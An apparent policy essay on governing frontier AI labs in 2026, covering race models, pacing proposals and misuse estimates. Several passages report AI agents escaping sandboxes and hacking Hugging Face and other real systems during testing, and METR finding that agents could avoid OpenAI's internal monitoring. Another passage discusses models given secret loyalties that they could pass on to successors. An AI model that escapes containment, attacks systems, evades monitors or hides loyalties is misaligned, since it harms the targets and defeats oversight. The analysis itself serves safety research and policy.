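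Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and the company connected them to the Hugging Face break-in the next day.

OpenAI already had software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not used it on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation. OpenAI also found that running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make attacks on infrastructure over a hundred times less likely.

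OpenAI warns that open models will soon have comparable abilities. Other people may then have accidents like this one, though few could run a model for the enormous amount of reasoning done by the agents that caused most of the trouble. But an equally capable open model in July would not have helped prevent the breach. Better monitoring or a quicker response to the warnings in May might have prevented it, and only OpenAI could have provided either.

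### The two pauses in training

OpenAI's leaders isolated the model's weights and stopped some other work. On 18 August the company announced that it was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems (Reuters, *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Eight days later some research was slowly resuming, but the largest planned training run remained on hold.

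The company also changed its rules to require monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

Despite these changes, agents escaped from a secure sandbox again in September, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models. In October the company decided to stop giving frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

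The second escape suggests that OpenAI restarted some work in August before its containment was good enough. But its leaders paused again within days of the escape, even though the first pause had already delayed their research at significant cost. Hugging Face could close its own security holes but could not halt a training run at OpenAI. Moonshot and Z.AI could not halt one either, however good their open models were.

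### Accidents at other labs

A sceptic might answer that careful leaders at one lab make little difference if every lab has accidents. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed after the breach that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

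Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did during a task. It missed the fourth, which happened in January, until August, when it was gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Nobody outside Anthropic could have done this search, and if the company had not looked through its own transcripts, the public would probably never have heard of the January incident.

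*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached real systems, but a model's willingness to keep attacking despite signs that a target is real is a separate problem.

When similar accidents can happen at several labs, each lab's honesty is more valuable, because a competitor can learn from a published failure without repeating it. Good governance at only one lab also leaves most of the total risk in place. In the illustration above, the other four labs still have a 4 percent chance each.

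### What METR found inside the two companies

Just after the breach, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's monitoring. From 21 July to 11 August they had access to the company's code and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers, according to Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. They wanted to know how much of the agents' work the system monitored and whether an agent could get around it.

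METR estimated that OpenAI's internal monitoring system could cover only about 75 to 94 percent of the work that agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models did inside the company. It also found several ways agents could in principle have avoided monitoring. These findings describe the system as it stood on 21 July, before the changes OpenAI made that summer. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since said it fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but that METR has not checked the fixes.

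METR's review of Anthropic was less intensive. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they thought this was mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

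That reassurance is only temporary, because Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable. If it succeeds, the company's safety will depend increasingly on the safeguards METR trusted less.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the use of AI to automate AI research. It again agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR gave its main conclusions freely but had to leave out most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. That explanation may well be sincere, but it means that the fear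 of being copied, which drives the replacement argument, also makes labs harder to oversee.

Public commitments are also weakest on internal use. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained in October that a framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance had no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the framework as giving the company necessary flexibility. Some flexibility is reasonable when the technology changes every few months. But OpenAI's equivalent document also has little on internal use, so regulators currently have few promises to enforce in the area where an open model helps least.

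### How a small group could seize power

A lab's leaders could also do harm deliberately, alone or with government officials. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group take over a country.

People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. A general needs soldiers, and a president who ignores an election result needs officials to keep the state running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this protection.

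Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways people inside a lab could abuse their power. A leader could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone at a lab could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it seemed to serve its users but would side with one person at a critical moment. If that model helped train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. A few people might also have sole access to models far better than anyone else's at military planning, hacking or persuasion.

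The argument depends heavily on how completely AI can replace people. A company with highly capable models but no soldiers would still have its data centres in a country whose government could send police or cut off the power. A takeover by a lab's leaders alone therefore seems less likely than one by officials who already command an army and have a lab's help. A takeover may not require full automation, since a ruler who needs a tenth as many helpers can choose them more carefully.

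The Hugging Face breach provides a little evidence on both sides. The agents divided up work and pooled what they learned, but they got in each other's way. Some refused on ethical grounds, which suggests that models could check their owners, but whoever controls a model's training can try to train the refusals out.

Secret loyalties would be hard for outsiders to rule out. Anthropic argues in its risk report that the danger from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. But if METR is right to doubt that Anthropic's methods would reliably reveal unintended misalignment, those methods may do even worse against a loyalty that an insider deliberately hid.

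### Whether open models restore the balance

One reply is that a group can't dominate everyone else if everyone else has good AI too. This reply has some merit. Journalists, opposition parties and small states could use open models to defend their computers, analyse official documents and organise. A court or an army that runs its own downloaded copy doesn't depend on a company's goodwill.

Open models give more people access to capable AI, but not to everything else that makes AI powerful. Most people can't afford to run thousands of copies for long, and they can't download a stronger model that a lab has kept secret. If internal models speed up the lab's research, its secret lead may grow. A model also doesn't give anyone the authority to command troops, make arrests or freeze bank accounts.

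Open models can help an aspiring dictator. A government with large data centres could use a downloaded model to monitor its population, and no company could stop it by refusing service.

Narayanan and Kapoor have the opposite worry, that tight control over AI itself concentrates power, and the Hugging Face case partly supports them. Willison calls the case the strongest argument yet that unequal access to models is making software less secure. If three companies hold the best models, hospitals, courts and foreign governments depend on what those companies' executives will allow.

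Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar share part of this concern, since one of their remedies is for labs to give several independent groups access to powerful capabilities. For example, a lab could give a legislature's auditors the same model it gives the executive branch. This would end exclusive access without giving the model to criminals. However, the lab or the government could withdraw access later, which nobody can do with published weights. Open models a few months behind the frontier are therefore useful protection against being shut out, but they protect much less against people with a secret lead, a great deal of compute and official authority.

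### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 the American government tested whether a lab's leader would refuse its demands. Anthropic's contracts for national security work barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told his department that its AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), drawing on a court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept those terms, and that Anthropic refused on 26 February.

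The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and in March ordered the removal of its products within 180 days. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude. Anthropic says the label cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

The courts disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, quotes Lin's finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'". A week later a Pentagon official said the company was still designated a supply chain risk, according to *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

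Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority took seriously his warning that heavily restricted models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in November that a rehearing was likely, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

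The sceptic can point to OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, which Huamani reports was made just hours after the government punished Anthropic. If that deal allowed the uses Anthropic had rejected, Anthropic's refusal kept them from the Pentagon for less than a day. If it contained similar limits, two labs were refusing those uses. Either way, the possible replacement came from another closed lab, whose leaders chose the terms. Such a refusal works better when several labs' leaders are willing to make it, which is a reason to govern more of them. An open-weight model is harder to deal with, because the Pentagon has the computers to run one and would need nobody's consent.

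The refusal also made the government's demand public and led to a judgment on how far officials can go in punishing a company that turns them down, neither of which would have happened if the contract had been quietly changed.

One can fairly object to a chief executive deciding what an elected government's armed forces may do. Amodei used that power to protect citizens from surveillance, but another leader might use it for profit or to favour a political ally. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are so "staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would hardware. Like Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, they worried that a model might serve someone other than its user. Lin saw no stated basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, but a military that relies on a private company's AI has good reason to want more than the company's own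 assurances.

Governments also have influence over releases. In the summer of 2026 Washington considered limiting foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but held off after Anthropic added guardrails, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). OpenAI spent weeks discussing possible misuse with officials before widely releasing its latest models. The prospect of export restrictions alone seems to have changed how Anthropic released a model. The government was pressing Anthropic for stronger safeguards then, whereas in February it had tried to remove restrictions. Anyone who relies on the state to restrain a lab's leaders therefore has to consider what the state wants from them.

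## Whether one lab's slowdown survives competition

A lab's leaders can also choose to develop their next model more slowly. OpenAI paused twice in 2026, both times after accidents, but Anthropic announced a delay in November that wasn't prompted by one. The sceptic objects that a competitor will take the lead, so the world will reach the same dangerous capabilities almost as soon, perhaps with someone less careful in charge.

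### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster and otherwise succeeds.

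A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up can win by choosing slightly less than 0.6, which is worth almost 0.6 to it. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the runner-up cuts its precautions and races. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety to 0.4. The runner-up would then need a level below 0.2 to win, which is worth no more than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it gets by losing. The leader still wins, but with a 60 percent chance of disaster. The general rule, up to a maximum of 1, is

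leader's safety = lead / enmity

The chance of disaster rises to 80 percent if the lead shrinks to 0.1, but if the lead grows to 0.5, the leader can be completely safe and still win. Adding teams makes it more likely that one is close behind the leader. With a maximum capability of 1 and enmity of 0.5, the average chance of disaster rises from 42 percent with two teams to 67 percent with five.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that the first powerful AI settles everything, that each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit, and that teams choose their precautions without making agreements. Real labs release a series of AI systems, and some safety work makes those systems more useful to customers. But even without those exact assumptions, a lab with a narrow lead has to choose between taking precautions and staying ahead.

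### What openness does to a lead

Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that developers reduce that slack when they share their source code and research. If everyone has the same algorithms, teams differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front. His example is a control method that takes six months to design and test after the rest of an advanced AI system works. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead has to skip it or let a competitor overtake it. A large pool of competitors will probably include at least one that skips the work.

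Bostrom didn't think openness was bad on the whole. He favoured sharing safety methods and thought openness made it less likely that a small group would monopolise the benefits of AI.

Most open-weight developers in 2026 keep their training data and code private, so their published weights probably shorten the leaders' lead less than the full openness Bostrom imagined would.

Open models are also only part of the competition. In the race model, the leader's precautions depend only on its lead over the runner-up, and the runner-up to an American closed lab is usually another American closed lab. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic stopped work tomorrow,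 OpenAI or Google would probably overtake it before Moonshot did. The argument that Moonshot's Kimi makes Anthropic's restraint pointless would therefore have applied already to OpenAI's GPT.

Chinese developers matter more if the American labs slow down together. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that the American lead was four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. A halt by Anthropic alone would slow Chinese developers much less, since they could keep learning from GPT and Gemini.

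### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he would extend the delay if necessary.

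Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, points out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. In its prospectus a few weeks earlier, Anthropic had treated slowing down as a task for the whole industry, so it did more alone than it had told investors to expect.

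Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Dearnaley suspects that the delay reduced Anthropic's lead by less than that, because OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn, and Chinese labs were falling behind as distillation became harder. If so, Anthropic slowed down when it had some slack, as the race model would predict, and might not do it again with a competitor close behind.

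Dearnaley also explains why a cautious lab might refuse to stop altogether. Suppose a lab thinks the chance of a good outcome is 80 percent if it builds advanced AI first and 60 percent if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then seem to make a good outcome less likely. But every lab can reason this way, and if each believes it is the careful one, they all keep going.

Another commenter asked how anyone could know the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that such a public statement would give employees a reason to speak up if the delay was fake. That offers some protection, but only if an employee knows the original schedule and is willing to talk.

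### Why six weeks may buy two or three days

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, the AI Futures Project estimated that the pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports this estimate and says it is probably a little too low.

The estimate comes from the group's computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. It assumes that Anthropic delays one pretraining run while the rest of its research continues. During the six weeks, researchers can still improve algorithms, prepare data and run experiments, so the AI model they begin training in January should be better than the one they would have begun in November. This recovers most of the lost time, leaving a delay of two or three days out of 42, or 5 to 7 percent.

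The 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up, because it applies to every new model, and each model put to use late does less to speed up development of the next. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to study when superintelligence would arrive. They explain that waiting slows a lab fairly little because its researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, studied a limit on the share of its compute a company may use to make models more capable.

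| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
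| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 percent cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

All these figures come from forecasters at the AI Futures Project or people using its model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The model is also sensitive to assumptions that are hard to check. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether an experimental result will matter in the real world. That change moved the forecast for AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. With that much uncertainty about the date, "two to three days" is only a rough estimate. The finding that a late start to one training run changes little while research continues is more robust.

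### What a count of days leaves out

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces risk without delaying new capabilities. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, the shift lowers it to 51 percent, and if the chance is 25 percent, to 14 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point.

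Those results depend on how much a given amount of compute improves safety, which is very uncertain. Anthropic has also moved researchers out of capabilities work, which differs from the change in Gan's model. Still, a count of days would value Gan's policy at zero, so that count can't be the right measure on its own.

The case for a slowdown is clearer when the lab uses the time to improve security. If a government steals a model soon after a lab trains it, the lab loses its lead regardless of its schedule. The AI Futures Project itself argues that slowing capabilities while quickly improving security could leave the United States further ahead at the most dangerous levels. A six-week slowdown that prevented a theft of Anthropic's weights would be worth far more than two or three days.

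One lab's practices may also affect its competitors. Amodei tries to encourage what he calls a "Race to the Top" by asking recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. OpenAI did announce embedded evaluators the month after Anthropic, and Amodei notes that a White House accord recommended similar steps across the industry. But he has an obvious reason to credit his own company, and OpenAI had just suffered a serious accident, which may have persuaded it on its own.

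Amodei concedes that being ahead makes an example more persuasive but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the added influence isn't worth the acceleration. He considers Anthropic's safety standard badly inadequate, so competitors who match it are still unsafe and have also had to go faster. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, though less well. Most of this criticism doesn't apply to a delay, since a competitor who copies it slows down too.

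### Letting competitors check

A lab has little reason to match a competitor's slowdown if it can't tell whether the slowdown is real. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log what their chips do, classify each job by whether it makes models more capable, and publish the totals after an independent auditor has checked them. In their illustration, a company that slows down cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute and raises the share used for customers from 19 to 51 percent.

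Classifying jobs is difficult because much safety research also makes models more capable, and a company under pressure could mislabel or hide its work. In the proposal's online version, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with extra measures.

A waiting period may be easier to check. annawang (2026) suggests in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that a lab send an auditor a "hash", a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and then, for a set number of days, use that model only for safety testing. The lab couldn't secretly substitute a newer model, because the newer model's hash would be different.

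All such schemes could make competitors less cautious. In the race model, Armstrong and colleagues found that teams took the most precautions when they knew nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, because a team that learns it is close behind has a reason to take more risks. Figures on compute could alarm a competitor in the same way. But real labs can make agreements, unlike the teams in the model, and an agreement to slow down is unlikely to last if its members can't check on each other.

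### Proposals for slowing down together

In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer that all slow down, but each gains by continuing, whatever the others do. Employees of the leading labs made the same point in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), writing that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research.

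The letter had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later more than 1,300. Signers included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. Fortune (2026) called the request careful and slightly vague. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a comment that he would like labs to start designing these tools before the government gets involved.

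Amodei's November essay is more definite. Besides the compulsory tests he asked for in July, he wants a law that requires risk assessments and embedded evaluators and lets the government block dangerous internal training as well as dangerous releases. He also proposes a speed limit that would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait. He opposes a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because people would lose its benefits. He argues that the United States should also seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

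The AI Futures Project supports much of this but thinks it falls far short. Lifland says the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American labs would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. The group expects a slowdown within the United States to gain about a year at most, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

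The disagreement is mainly about how hard it is to make very advanced AI safe. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than any American lead. American rules might be enough if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, they can at best prepare for an agreement with China.

Others have suggested ways for the labs to begin without a law. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have a developer pause some of its work if its model failed tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would hear about it and pause related work too. Pachocki has proposed common limits that developers commit not to cross until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. He would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover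 (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help less than other proposals would, though it would still help, partly because companies could game the measure.

### Doubts about slowing down

Some critics doubt that a slowdown is wise. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks a country that halted AI progress might have to resume it later from a worse position. He is more open to adjusting the speed, but complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means in practice, so people can easily support the idea without being able to defend a specific version. Delay would also prolong illness and death if advanced AI would cure diseases. Bostrom observed that almost 1 percent of the world's population dies each year, so anyone who cares mainly about people alive now has a strong reason not to wait. This is a much stronger argument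 against decades of delay than against six weeks.

Other critics doubt that governments can act in time. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog estimates that an enforceable American rule would take four to six years, because even after Congress passes a law, an agency needs money, staff and a long consultation. The reader notes that Congress took about 15 months after the financial collapse to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, even with a visible disaster to respond to. If the forecasts in the table are roughly right, such a rule would take effect after the event it was meant to prevent.

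Governments can move faster with powers they already have. Fortune reported that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks in 2026, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Claims Journal later reported only that Washington was considering limits on foreign access to the Anthropic models. These measures affected who could use a model, but the labs could presumably still use it to build the next one.

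A slow legislature makes the labs' own leaders more important in the short run. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) argues that people worried about AI should concentrate on persuading labs to slow down within 6 to 12 months without government involvement, or on winning a law or executive order in California. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws made a similar appeal in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They called on frontier labs to coordinate with each other, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

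### Whether the rules could cover open-weight developers

An American law could cover Meta's or Amazon's open models as easily as Claude, but rules designed for closed labs would fit them awkwardly. One option from the AI Futures Project would require companies to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers. A closed lab's customers use the lab's own chips, but many users of an open-weight model run it elsewhere, so its developer might struggle to reach 70 percent even if the model was popular. Regulators would have to find a way to count that use or set a different limit.

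Another gap in annawang's proposed waiting period is that it limits how a lab uses its new model internally but not when the lab publishes the weights. A developer that published on the first day would give every other lab a research tool while it waited itself. Legislators would need to delay publication too, which seems manageable, since Z.AI chose to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks.

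The longer labs have to wait before using their own new models for AI research, the more of a problem open models become. If American labs had to wait 60 to 90 days, the models they could use would usually still be better than an open model four months behind. But the AI Futures Project's best guess is that labs should use only models at least nine months old for AI research. By then, a newer open model might well be better than any of their own models they were allowed to use. The rule would therefore have to cover every model a lab uses, including downloaded ones, and it still wouldn't bind Chinese companies.

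Many followers might also fall outside the rules, depending on where regulators set the threshold. annawang would exempt models below a certain level of ability, and Dean and Larsen discuss limiting their scheme to frontier companies. Such exemptions spare small developers a lot of paperwork, and a developer months behind the leaders doesn't determine how fast the frontier advances. But if the leaders slowed down for long enough, the followers would reach the threshold, and the rules would need to apply to them as soon as they did.

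For Chinese developers, that requires Beijing's agreement. In September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it, but it falls far short of a shared limit on training. The AI Futures Project expects an international agreement to need stronger checks than a domestic one, including devices that monitor data centres, because a government can hide chips far better than a company can. It also warns that if an agreement collapsed, the chips it had kept idle could let AI development accelerate very rapidly.

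### Changing the rules of the race

A lab's leaders have more influence over these rules than over their competitors' training schedules. Lawmakers listen to them, partly because a company that asks for limits on itself is harder to dismiss as ignorant of the technology. In the race model, agreements and trust between teams reduce enmity, and halving enmity doubles the precautions that a team with a small lead can take while staying ahead. A leader who offered competitors a share of the benefits, or accepted inspection by them, could therefore make the race safer without giving up the lab's first place.

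The same influence lets leaders ask for rules that mainly hurt others. According to The AI Daily Brief, OpenAI signed July's letter defending open models after a short delay, and Anthropic did not sign it. Days later, senior people from both companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. One can support both letters, but if Bostrom is right that openness shortens a leader's lead, the open models OpenAI defended would make it harder to achieve the slowdown its chief scientist wants.

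Anthropic's requests also serve its own interests only in part. Tighter chip controls would mostly hurt its Chinese competitors, but its proposals for federal law would burden Anthropic as well, because Amodei wants states to still be able to pass stricter rules in most areas and doesn't want compliance to protect AI companies from lawsuits. Neither he nor Pachocki can make the other labs accept a common limit. But either of their companies could publish audited figures on its own compute use without waiting for Congress, a competitor or the Chinese government.

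## How to estimate the value of governing one lab's leaders

A funder with limited money has to decide whether a stronger board at one lab is worth more than, say, faster repair of software. Nobody can put a reliable figure on either, but a short calculation shows which facts the answer depends on. For any decision that governance might change:

harm avoided = (difference in harm per month × months until a substitute arrives) + lasting difference

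The difference in harm per month is between two things the lab might realistically do. It is large if the lab would otherwise have released a hacking model with no safeguards, but if the lab would have released the model with good filters, it includes only the misuse that gets past them. The lasting difference is what remains after the substitute arrives, such as an averted catastrophe, and it can be negative.

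The result still leaves out the downside of restraint. As a Lawfare article points out, giving defenders a head start also delays a model's benefits to everyone else, so the estimate should subtract the value lost to that delay.

### Which substitute ends the delay

Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers gets little help from a rival lab's closed model if its safeguards work. For misuse, the months to count are therefore those until an unguarded model of similar ability appears, usually an open one. No downloadable model substitutes for a reckless training run, so the value of preventing one depends on whether another lab does the same thing. For the pace of development, the substitute is the next lab in line, and the number to use is how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Forecasters put that delay at two or three days for Anthropic's six-week postponement.

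Substitutes also reach different people at different times. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a state agency might steal a model's weights, distil the model or buy access through an intermediary, while a small defender may have none of these routes. In Commey's mathematical model, restriction gives skilled attackers an advantage in access if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. But publishing the AI model would help amateur attackers most, since they have hardly any other way to get one.

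Few criminals have the 64 or more linked AI chips that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3. For the rest, the delay lasts until a hosting company offers the model without checking customers closely, or until a smaller model matches it.

### A misuse example

The inputs in this example are illustrative. Suppose attackers with a new hacking model would do 100 units of harm a month while every weakness is open, and that harm falls in proportion as defenders fix them. Defenders who have the model fix half of the remaining weaknesses every three months, so

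share remaining = 0.5^(months / 3)

If the lab releases the model without safeguards on the first day, attackers and defenders start together. Harm begins at 100 units a month and halves every three months, for a total of about 433 units (100 × 3 / ln 2). If the lab gives the model only to defenders, attackers start when an open model arrives and find less to attack.

| Months until an open model | Weaknesses remaining | Total harm | Harm avoided |
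|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 433 | 0 |
| 4 | 40% | 172 | 261 |
| 6 | 25% | 108 | 325 |
| 8 | 16% | 68 | 365 |

With a four-month lag, restriction avoids an average of 65 units a month for four months. It makes no lasting difference, because the same 40 percent of weaknesses would be open in month four either way.

If defenders do nothing until the open model arrives and then start repairs at the same speed, attackers find every weakness unrepaired in month four, and the total is again 433. The lab has postponed the harm by four months without avoiding any of it. In the formula, a lasting difference of minus 261 cancels the 261 units avoided during the delay, because an early release would have prompted repairs sooner. If defenders cover only half of the vulnerable software, half of the benefit disappears.

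Not knowing when the open model will arrive also makes restriction less valuable. Commey gives the chance that defenders protect a system in time as

chance = r / (r + s) × (1 − e^(−(r + s)w))

where r is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, s is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and w is the length of the head start. In Commey's example, defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, so a year's head start works only 11 percent of the time. A longer one would barely help. Applied to the example above, with a substitute that takes four months on average but could come at any time, the formula gives a 48 percent chance of fixing a given weakness first. A fixed lag of four months gives 60 percent.

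### How fast repairs go in practice

Assuming that the weaknesses halve every three months is probably optimistic. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 fixes, according to a message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 fixes (Anthropic, 2026). The number of reported flaws with no known fix had tripled to about 4,460.

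Even if every fix since May was for a flaw reported by then, about 65 percent of the flaws open in May were still open more than five months later. At that rate, the number still open halves about every 8.5 months, so 72 percent of weaknesses would remain after a four-month lag and 52 percent after eight months.

The true rate may be better. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public count covers only open-source projects, so it misses flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Some reports are also wrong. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, spent hours checking five "confirmed" findings and found only one minor flaw.

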